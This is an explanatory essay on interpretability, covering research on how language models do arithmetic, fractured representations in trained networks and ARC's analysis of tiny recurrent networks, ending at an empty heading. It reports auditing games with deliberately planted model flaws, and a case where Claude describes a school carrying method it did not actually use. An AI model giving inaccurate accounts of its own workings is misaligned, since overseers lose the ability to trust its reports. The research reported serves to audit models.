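Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic's goal is that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also hopes for an "MRI for AI" that would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models, but he places that later, between 2030 and 2035.

Amodei bases his confidence on the pace of recent work. Researchers had identified more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and had begun to trace the circuits that connect features. For instance, when somebody asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". In another experiment, one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools.

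He acknowledges that much work remains. Even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them. Researchers had traced only a few circuits, by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions.

Detecting most problems is a more modest aim than understanding everything important. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how its cells became abnormal, and a developer might find a feature linked to deception without recognising the algorithm around it. Anthropic could therefore reach its target even if many of a model's concepts were alien, as long as the dangerous behaviour left detectable signs. It could also miss the target even if Explanatory Optimism is true, if researchers found the explanations too late.

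### Explanations that nobody can find or finish

Explanatory Optimism implies that explanations of a machine's concepts exist, but it gives no method for finding them. Suppose the designers of the Jane Street network had replaced MD5 with a private hash function of the same length. Any programmer could still follow a description of the function, but Alex found MD5 by trying published functions, which would not have included the private one.

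Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that no general procedure can find the best explanation for every model, dataset and purpose. A practical method has to start with assumptions, and it may miss explanations that don't fit them. Sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that activations are weighted sums of a few active features. Optimists can reply that hash functions are unusually hard to reverse because people designed them to be, while ordinary training doesn't reward a network for hiding its method. But Amodei observes that ordinary training also does nothing to make the method legible.

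An explanation can also be too long to use. If a model has a billion features and a reader spends one minute on each, working 2,000 hours a year, reading the whole list once would take more than 8,000 years. That doesn't include the circuits that connect the features. How much detail a person needs depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". A rough account may be enough for steering a model, but a guarantee about its behaviour requires a far more detailed one.

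Optimists argue that people can use tools and develop new vocabulary to understand learned algorithms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strong principle allows for sufficient time, concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools. Good notation can make a hard procedure routine. For example, a child can learn to multiply 47 by 36, though multiplying XLVII by XXXVI is awkward. Software can store the parts of an explanation that a reader isn't using, and researchers already use AI systems to label features. Understanding can also come with years of education. A five-year-old can't follow group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, but may be able to at twenty.

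These aids have limits. An AI tool's summary of a billion features doesn't count as recognition if nobody can check it. Time is also short. Amodei thinks AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, several years before the MRI he expects. An explanation that took twenty years to learn would satisfy the strong principle, but the model it explained would probably be long out of use by then.

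Allowing unlimited time also makes the principle hard to refute, because a defender can always say that people need more of it. Current failures to understand large models are weak evidence against the principle, since optimists expect them at this stage. A stronger counterexample would be a feature that is important to a model and well defined. Suppressing it would ruin the model's performance, and other AI systems could learn to predict when it is active. Capable people would have studied it for years with the best available teaching and still failed to understand it, while learning other concepts that took just as long to describe. The most likely explanation would then be that the concept was alien.

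The natural abstraction hypothesis is easier to test. Evidence would count against it if networks with different designs learned about the same environment and predicted it equally well, but used summaries that nobody could translate into one another. If Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth is right about where alien concepts occur, researchers should find a model's concepts about electrons fairly easy to read and its concepts about its own thinking much harder. To test Amodei's target, developers could repeat the planted-flaw experiment on the most capable models of 2027 and count how many flaws the teams with interpretability tools find that teams without them miss.

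## The case that there is often no compact algorithm to find

Some researchers think many trained networks contain a large collection of partial rules that together usually produce the right answer, rather than an elegant or alien algorithm. They doubt an assumption that optimists and pessimists about interpretability tend to share, that a trained network contains a procedure somebody could in principle write down. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether people would understand that procedure.

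Addition, for example, has a compact algorithm that children learn at school, but a network that adds correctly may use a different method. If it does, someone who searches its weights for the school algorithm won't find it, however much mathematics they know.

### A formula that the network never learned

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published a small trained network and challenged people to find the hidden function he had used to label its training examples, and to explain how the network worked. The network was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and answered 0 or 1. Its answers for all 12,769 possible pairs fit in a black-and-white picture with one square per pair. In the same kind of picture of the hidden function, the boundaries between black and white included the line x + y = 133 and the curve x² = 200√y. The network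 labelled 98.6% of the pairs correctly.

Two researchers reached their solution in about 24 working hours. They first simplified the network by fixing its attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much information flows from each input to the answer, at its average values. The simplified network still labelled 92.7% of pairs correctly, and it did so with two tests. Each test looks up one score for x and another for y, adds them, and compares the total with a threshold. The network answers 1 if the pair passes both:

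u₁(x) + v₁(y) > t₁ and u₂(x) + v₂(y) > t₂

These tests reproduced 97.9% of the simplified network's answers and 91.5% of the original's. The scores come from four lists of 114 numbers each, which is far less data than a table of 12,769 labels but far more than a few formulas. The solvers concluded that the network had memorised the shapes in the picture in compressed form. They argued that nobody could recover Casper's function from the weights because the network had never learned it.

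Casper accepted the solution with a reservation. He thought researchers had encouraged a false belief that networks fundamentally learn programs, because they usually chose which networks to explain. He also saw a problem for anyone who hopes to learn science from trained networks, since a person could understand this network very well and still not learn the rule behind its data.

A later analysis of the same network found more order in it. Each row of Casper's picture follows one of six patterns, such as all white, or black and then white. The analysis found that some of the network's units colour a whole row, while others colour it inwards from the left or right edge. Four hand-picked units out of 1,024 were enough to match the network's answer on 98.7% of pairs. The first solvers had expected the variation in attention to be mostly noise, but restoring it in one of the eight attention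 heads (the separate parts that carry out attention) raised agreement with the original network from 92.9% to 97.1%.

On both accounts, the network only approximates the boundaries, so it probably doesn't contain the exact formulas. But one team saw a memorised picture where another analyst saw a set of rules for colouring rows, which shows how hard it is to establish that a network has no compact algorithm.

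### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Arithmetic in large language models is a more important test, because nobody designed the task as a puzzle and the models learned it from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave short problems such as 226 − 68 to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and looked for the parts of each model that produced the answer.

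Their main method was activation patching, which involves running the model on one problem, replacing one component's activations with those from another problem, and measuring how much the answer changes. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. Ordinary layers of units in the second half of the network then raised the score of the correct answer. This circuit kept 96% of the model's performance when every other component was held at its average activation. In each of those later layers, about 200 units, or 1.5% of the total, were enough.

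Nikankin and colleagues then plotted the activation of each important unit for every pair of numbers. Many plots showed a simple pattern. For example, one unit was active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range.

A few such rules can quickly narrow down an answer. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, the first unit favours answers from 150 to 180, and a second favours answers ending in 8, because the two numbers end in 6 and 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 get support from both units. If a third unit favours answers between 140 and 165, then 158 has the most support. No unit subtracts, and no rule is sufficient alone. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection of rules of thumb a "bag of heuristics".

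Their program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one type of rule that people could describe. To check that the rules mattered, they switched off all the units matched to one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model could still solve many of the affected problems because other rules also favoured the right answer. Switching off units from several applicable rules at once reduced accuracy much more.

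The model's mistakes also fit this account. A child who forgets to carry makes an error at an identifiable step. When Llama got a problem wrong, Nikankin and colleagues found that more rules applied, on average, than when it got one right, but they added slightly less to the correct answer's score. In Pythia, whose developers saved copies of the model throughout training, the rules accumulated gradually, with no sign that a different method had come first.

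None of these rules contains an alien concept. A ten-year-old understands what it means for an answer to lie between 150 and 180. But a reader would have no explanation for why thousands of small contributions together produce 158 rather than 157, beyond the fact that training adjusted them until they did. This resembles Wolfram's wall of stones, except that here people can identify most of the stones.

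The account has weaknesses. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule themselves, and counted a unit as a match if its overlap with a rule exceeded 60%, so a unit could match a rule and still do things the rule didn't describe. All four models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, the smallest piece of text a model handles. The school method works on separate digits, so models that read one digit at a time might learn something closer to it.

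### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1-8B, and reached a very different conclusion. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They found that the models represent a number partly by its position on a line and partly by its position on several circles. On a circle with period 10, for instance, every step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so 6, 16 and 26 all lie at the same angle. A point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, the shape of a corkscrew. Kantamneni and Tegmark used circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which describe a number a with nine values:

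a, and the pair cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each T = 2, 5, 10, 100

To test whether GPT-J used this information, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number and then replaced the activations for that number. Inserting the activations for the right number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Activations reconstructed from the nine values raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size, so the helix was a good description of the information the model used.

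A model that represents numbers as positions on circles can add them by adding angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark think their models do this, using a version of the Clock algorithm that researchers had already found in small networks trained on clock arithmetic. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 places 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180. The position at 180 degrees is 5, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

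The second circle would be enough by itself if the model were perfectly precise. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10, they are 36 degrees apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles for accuracy, much as people write digits instead of measuring lengths with a slide rule.

The steps happen in roughly known parts of GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position in the text. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. About 1% of the model's units were enough for it to solve 80% of the problems.

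One gap is in the central step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines the angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

They could not isolate this calculation in the network. They also accept that a model may combine rotation with other methods, particularly in Llama, where the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer.

### Two paths to 95

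*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds numbers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the model's own units. They then traced which features activated which others on a given input, and checked the results by altering activations in the original model.

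For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One approximates the sum. In it, a feature for adding something near 57 helps activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit exactly. A feature for a number ending in 9 activates one for adding something ending in 9, which leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and then to a feature for sums ending in 5.

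The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate of 92 is wrong, but the last digit will still pick out the right sum as long as the estimate is off by no more than 4 in either direction. The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums, which many people also rely on.

A reader can recognise and even use this method once somebody explains it. It needs only a rough estimate, a small table and a rule for combining them, so it is more compact than you would expect from a bag of thousands of heuristics.

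Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had found the answer. It described the school method, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens to get 95. The traced features for that conversation were the same as before, with one path for the approximate sum and another for the last digit. Claude's description gets the 6 and the 9 right, but carrying is not part of the method the researchers found.

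Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how a model learns. It learns to explain addition by imitating people's explanations of their own methods in its training text, but it learns to add because training adjusts its weights until the sums come out right. Nothing in this process makes the explanation match the calculation. Claude describes a method that gives the correct sum for any pair of numbers, but that isn't the method it used. People who want to recognise a model's algorithm therefore can't just ask the model, even about a task this simple.

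The traced account is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and that even for those it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. When the model adds 36 and 59, it may also use rules that the diagram does not show.

### How far the accounts conflict

Some of the apparent conflict between "a bag of heuristics" and "rotation on a helix" comes from describing the network at different levels. If a unit responds to the circle with period 10 and is active only near the angle for 5, Nikankin and colleagues would list it as a rule for answers ending in 5, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading a position on a helix. Both would be correct. The two paths in Claude are also consistent with a helix, whose period-10 circle carries the last digit and whose line and period-100 circle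 carry the approximate size, but nobody has shown that Claude's features are built this way.

Researchers still disagree about whether a model works out the sum as an intermediate result. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that it does, and they have good evidence. At some layers of GPT-J, nine values calculated from the sum alone described the activations at the last position better than a 27-value statistical summary. Nikankin and colleagues argue instead that many units directly raise the scores of possible answers. They consider circular patterns real but only part of a more complex mechanism.

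Both accounts could be right, depending on how the model performs the rotation, which nobody has isolated. Perhaps thousands of units each handle a small range of angles and together approximate a rotation. The model would then have a compact algorithm when described in terms of helices, even though its individual units would look like a bag of heuristics. A reader could recognise the overall plan but find no simple procedure for the rotation, its most important step.

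The case for rotation is based on addition, whereas Nikankin and colleagues studied all four basic operations. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tried the helix on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, it did worse than the statistical summary. Models may therefore use a tidier method for addition than for other arithmetic.

The best evidence that models are more than a bag of heuristics is that they reuse the same parts on unrelated problems. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude's feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced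 the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. *A geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes something similar in Llama 3.1-8B. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It seems to use the same machinery for several tasks that resemble addition.

All these models are old. GPT-J dates from 2021, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight model even in 2024. More capable models may have learned a cleaner method, or they may just have more and better rules.

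### One skull, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesise in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce this kind of disorder, which they call "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network has disconnected mechanisms for what should be one idea, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. In an image generator, for example, the units that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

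To show that this disorder is avoidable, Kumar and colleagues compared a trained network with tidy ones from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. Visitors looked at 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, and an evolutionary algorithm then varied the networks' weights and sometimes added units. One line of descent eventually produced a skull, though nobody had set a target.

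Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures were effectively identical. Since each picture shows its network's output for every input, the networks differed only internally.

These differences are easy to see because each hidden unit's activations also form a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. The network has only 24 distinct patterns, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units form a patchwork of many fine patterns that look nothing like a skull, and the two sides become symmetrical only in the output.

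The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink, while the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, every weight produced a meaningless distortion. The same contrast appeared with two other Picbreeder images and with networks that used only ReLU.

One possible explanation is that the trained network did contain tidy features but spread each over several units. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by looking at combinations of units and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the bred one still varied in meaningful ways. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point, in causal terms, that two networks can be equivalent to someone who only observes their outputs but behave differently once someone intervenes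 on them.

The skull therefore has a compact, readable solution that fits the layout gradient descent was given, but training produced a different one. Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery matters. Picbreeder's visitors came across symmetry long before anything resembled a skull, and every later picture inherited it. The trained network was trained directly on the target image and learned the two sides separately. The problem may not be specific to gradient descent, since an earlier experiment that used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to pursue fixed target images also produced bloated networks.

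The evidence that large language models have the same problem is much weaker. In all three trials, GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, the image generator in GPT-4o could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Kumar and colleagues read such failures as signs that a model has separate mechanisms for the same idea, but a model could also fail on apes' hands because it has seen few of them.

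When a failure disappears in a newer model, Kumar and colleagues reply that the fracture may remain, hidden by better coverage. The skull shows that this is possible, but their reply means that good answers can never count against the hypothesis, so researchers have to look inside the model to test it. Kumar and colleagues cite Claude's approximate path for 36 + 59 as a sign of disorder, but Claude also reuses its feature for 6 and 9 in tables and citations, which is close to the opposite of fracture.

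A more basic objection is that the test images are special. Each one came from Picbreeder, so Kumar and colleagues knew in advance that a tidy network for it existed. Picbreeder's visitors also kept choosing networks whose offspring looked interesting, which favours networks that change in orderly ways when someone alters a weight. Gradient descent, by contrast, trained each network to match a single picture. Representing a skull's symmetry gave no advantage, because the network did not have to draw any other skulls.

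Kumar and colleagues grant much of this. They call the setting a toy domain and propose training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight, and eventually a vast number. The network might learn that all skulls are roughly symmetrical and reorganise around that fact, or it might only add more patches and make fewer errors. Even if it does reorganise, they expect disorder to persist wherever examples are scarce, as in new areas of science.

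## Whether a short solution is easy to understand

Even if training finds a compact algorithm for a task, it may be no easier to understand than a long one. Wolfram's smallest arrays were harder to read than a larger one, although optimists about interpretability tend to expect short algorithms to be easier. Very small programs and networks are a good test because a reader can see the whole of one at once, so size can't be what makes it hard to understand.

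### Measuring simplicity

Computer scientists measure the simplicity of a string of symbols by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print 0 in a loop. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list them. The first million binary digits of π look as disordered as coin flips, but their complexity is low, because a few lines of code can calculate them. Someone who saw only the digits would probably never guess that a short program could print them.

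A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. Sorting a list takes one word in Python, which has a built-in sorting procedure, but many instructions in machine code. A network's language consists of weights and simple functions such as ReLU. Some operations are short in this language, such as working out how far one number exceeds another, which takes a single unit. An instruction to remember a number's position in a list is easy for a person to write, but a network has to build that memory out of weights.

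Translating a program from one general-purpose language to another provably adds at most a fixed amount to its length. This hardly matters for long programs, but for a program of a few hundred bits the fixed amount can be larger than the program. So an algorithm that a network can represent compactly may need a long description in terms a person would use.

### Why training favours simple functions

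There is good evidence that networks tend to compute simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied which functions a network computes when its weights are random. They drew 100 million sets of weights for a ten-layer network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, and a function gives 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the researchers estimated each function's complexity, K, with a compression method that finds repeated pieces in its list of 128 answers.

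If all functions were equally likely, the sample would consist almost entirely of complicated ones, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Instead, the probability of a function f dropped exponentially as its complexity rose, following a limit of the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b)

where a and b are constants. In ordinary networks the two effects roughly cancelled out, so a random network was about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity.

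Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on the right answers for 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and nearly all of them are wrong about much of the other half. A learner that picked one of these functions at random did no better than chance. The networks did far better, but only when the function they had to learn was simple.

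To check whether the preference for simplicity was responsible, the researchers weakened it. They replaced ReLU with a smooth S-shaped function and drew the starting weights from a wider range, which makes such a network's behaviour more chaotic. These networks also learned the training half perfectly, but they made significantly more mistakes on the other half when the target was simple. They still favoured the simplest functions over the average by a factor of about 10²⁵, but this was not enough to outweigh the number of complicated ones. When the target was very complicated, both kinds of network did badly.

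This is strong evidence about what small networks compute, but not about how they compute it. The complexity measure depends only on a network's outputs, so two networks with identical outputs get the same score, even if one is as tidy inside as the Picbreeder skull network and the other is as disordered as its trained copy.

Some researchers suspect that deep learning not only favours simple functions but also searches for short programs with reusable parts. As evidence, they point to the few networks in which people have found such a program. They think other networks look messy because people study them at the wrong level, much as measuring individual transistors in a games console would not reveal the rules of the game. If they are right, more learned algorithms are compact than it appears from the weights, but people would still have to understand a compact algorithm after finding it.

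### Four instructions for the sign of a number

In 1987 the computer scientist Henry Massalin described a program called the superoptimizer, which looks for the shortest sequence of processor instructions that does a small job. It tries short sequences first, then longer ones, until one gives the right results. One job was to find the sign of a whole number, which is 1 if the number is positive, 0 if it is zero and −1 if it is negative. Programmers normally do this by comparing the number with zero and treating each case separately. The superoptimizer found a solution with four arithmetic instructions and no comparisons.

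The number starts in a storage location, A, and the answer ends up in another, B, whose starting value doesn't matter. The processor also keeps a carry bit, which becomes 1 when an addition overflows or a subtraction borrows, and 0 otherwise.

| Instruction | Starting with 5 | Starting with 0 | Starting with −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add A to itself | A = 10, carry 0 | A = 0, carry 0 | A = −6, carry 1 |
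| Subtract B and the carry from B | B = 0, carry 0 | B = 0, carry 0 | B = −1, carry 1 |
| Replace A with 0 minus A minus the carry | A = −10, carry 1 | A = 0, carry 0 | A = 5, carry 1 |
| Add B and the carry to B | B = 1 | B = 0 | B = −1 |

Most people who read the four instructions would not see that they find a sign, and running them on three numbers shows only that they work for those three. The explanation depends on how processors store negative numbers. In a 32-bit location, −3 is stored as 2³² − 3, so doubling it overflows. The first carry is therefore 1 exactly when the number is negative, and the second instruction turns this into −1 or 0 in B. The third instruction has to borrow unless it is subtracting nothing at all, so its carry is 1 exactly when the original number is not zero. If n is 1 for a negative number and p is 1 for a number other than zero, the last instruction calculates

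sign = p − 2n

which gives 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and 1 − 2 = −1 for a negative one.

A programmer can follow this in a few minutes, and it uses only concepts found in a processor's manual. The program is hard to recognise because it is so short. The carry bit means "negative" after one instruction and "not zero" two instructions later, and nothing in the program marks the change. Massalin's program therefore shows that a compact algorithm can be hard to recognise from its code, but it is not evidence that people could not understand one after an explanation.

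### Short rules with unpredictable results

Some short programs remain puzzling even after people understand every step. The best-known examples are Turing machines, minimal computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. A machine with five states and two symbols has a table of ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The busy beaver problem is to find the machine that runs for the most steps on a blank tape before it halts.

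An online collaboration settled the five-state problem in 2024 by proving that the longest run is 47,176,870 steps. Mathematicians know what the winning machine is doing. In effect, it starts with x = 0 and repeatedly applies a rule that depends on the remainder when x is divided by 3:

- If the remainder is 0, replace x with (5x + 18)/3.
- If the remainder is 1, replace x with (5x + 22)/3.
- If the remainder is 2, halt.

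This gives 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. The last number leaves a remainder of 2, so the machine halts. The explanation reduces 47 million steps to 14 calculations, each easy to check. It goes no further, much as Wolfram would expect, and there is no obvious reason why the first remainder of 2 comes so late.

When the five-state proof appeared, nobody could explain a six-state machine called Antihydra even in this way. The machine in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly adds half of the current number, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so the machine very probably never halts, but nobody could prove this.

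These machines show that a person can know a short rule completely and still not know what it will do. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because researchers chose them from an enormous number of machines for being hard to predict. An ordinary neural network runs for a fixed number of steps, so it is certain to halt. It is more useful to ask how often a network gives the right answer, and why.

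### Ten parameters for two numbers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, studied this question in very small neural networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which appeared in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 4, 9, 7, the answer is the third position.

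These networks are recurrent, which means that they take in one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. After each number x, the activations of the hidden units, h, change according to

new h = ReLU(W × old h + v × x)

where W contains the weights between hidden units and v the weights from the input. Once the list ends, another set of weights turns the activations into a score for each position, and the highest score is the network's answer. There are no biases. A network with d hidden units for lists of n numbers has d + d² + nd parameters.

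The smallest network in this family handles two numbers with two hidden units, so it has 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 parameters. ARC's analysis of it led to a version built by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. If the two units are A and B, each new number x changes them as follows:

new A = ReLU(x − A + B)

new B = ReLU(−x + A − B)

The score for the first position is A − B, and the score for the second is B − A. Both units start at 0. For the list (3, 1), the 3 makes A equal to 3 and leaves B at 0. The 1 then gives A = ReLU(1 − 3) = 0 and B = ReLU(−1 + 3) = 2. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second position, which holds the smaller number. For (1, 3), the 1 makes A equal to 1, and the 3 then gives A = 2 and B = 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position.

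The network works for any two different numbers. After the first number, A − B equals that number, whether it is positive or negative. After the second, A is the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and B is the amount by which the first exceeds the second. One of these is always zero, and the sign of A − B shows which number is smaller. The network is compact and easy to recognise as a solution after a short explanation.

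The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy sizes, and it makes about one mistake in 13,000. ARC worked out why. Any pair of numbers (x₀, x₁) is a point on a plane, and straight lines from the centre divide the plane into six regions. Within each region, the score for the second position minus the score for the first equals

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and differ from region to region. Four of the regions lie entirely on one side of the diagonal where x₀ and x₁ are equal. There, ARC only had to check which of a₀ and a₁ is larger to be sure that the network is always right. The other two regions contain the diagonal, and the network is right everywhere in them only if a₀ and a₁ are exactly equal.

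Training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. The line where the network changes its answer is therefore tilted slightly away from the diagonal, and the network is wrong for points in the thin gap between the line and the diagonal. The gaps in the two regions together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian, out of 2π radians in a full circle. ARC tests its networks on random numbers from a bell curve, so the points are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The expected error rate is therefore 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured.

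### Forty bits of surprise

ARC calls an error rate worked out from the weights in this way a mechanistic estimate, which is a prediction of a network's average behaviour made without trying sample inputs. ARC regards such an estimate as the explanation of why a network performs well, but some estimates are worthless as explanations. For example, someone who knew only that a network chooses between ten positions could estimate its accuracy at 10% by assuming it guesses at random.

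ARC judges estimates in two ways. One is to compare them with sampling, which estimates accuracy by running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers. For a network that is right about 95% of the time, a sample of 100 inputs will typically be off by about 2 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by about 0.2. A good mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. The estimate for the ten-parameter network easily meets this standard, since it took a handful of calculations and sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to match it.

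ARC's other test, surprise accounting, is stricter. It adds up, in bits, the coincidences an explanation depends on and any surprise that remains once somebody has the explanation. A check that could just as easily have gone the other way adds one bit, like correctly calling a coin flip. Finding that two numbers agree to within 1 part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. The account for the ten-parameter network is as follows.

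| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ are nearly equal in the other two regions | 22 |
| Surprise left over once the explanation is known | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights. The idea is that training had to bring about some coincidences for the network to work, and a full explanation should depend only on those. A list of the right answers to thousands of inputs would fail, because each answer adds to the total without making the next one less surprising.

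Nobody has measured how many bits of optimisation the ten-parameter network took. ARC argues that 40 bits is plausible, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ almost equal. The conclusion that the network is fully understood therefore depends partly on judgement, even for a network this small.

ARC's method also scales poorly to larger networks. It amounts to checking the regions one at a time, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the explanation would soon contain more bits than the weights.

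The next network ARC studied has 32 parameters and four hidden units. It handles lists of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC reduced the number of checks by treating parts of the network that are nearly mirror images as if they were identical. The resulting estimates roughly matched those from sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the network, though it is less sure than for the ten-parameter one. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is right 99.99% of the time.

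### The 432-parameter network

The largest network that ARC put substantial effort into has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, and handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Checking its regions is infeasible, so ARC looked for features in the hidden units instead.

Two units, numbers 2 and 4, are almost unaffected by the rest and together keep track of the largest number so far. Unit 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds the previous maximum, or 0 if it doesn't. Unit 2 holds that previous maximum. If the list begins 1, 4, 2, then unit 2 goes from 0 to 1 to 4, and unit 4 goes from 1 to 3 to 0. The two always add up to the largest number so far, which is 1, then 4, then 4 again. (If every number so far is negative, the total stays at 0.)

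Three more units build on these. Unit 7 holds the amount by which the largest number so far exceeds the newest. Unit 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the newest, and unit 1 instead ignores the number before that. ARC calls the quantities behind units 6 and 1 leave-one-out maxima, which help find the second-largest number. With the list 1, 4, 2, leaving out the 1 or the 2 gives a maximum of 4, while leaving out the 4 gives 2. Only leaving out the largest number changes the maximum, which then becomes the second-largest number.

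ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that calculates all ten leave-one-out maxima. It is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 hidden units, or 726 parameters with the same layout. As with Wolfram's arrays, the version people can read is larger than the one a search found. The comparison is not quite fair, because the hand-built network is also more accurate, and nobody has shown that a readable network with 95.3% accuracy would need more than 16 units.

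This is a considerable amount of understanding, but ARC still calls its explanation incomplete. It accounts for 5 of the 16 units, and most of the other 11 have strong connections to many units at once. ARC also could not match most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-built one, so the hand-built network shows how the task can be done but does not faithfully explain how the trained network does it. The descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and the errors grow as one unit builds on another. Without knowing how large these errors become, ARC cannot deduce why the accuracy is 95.3% rather than 80% or 99%. It would regard an estimate that matched sampling for this network as a major research breakthrough.

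### What readers found

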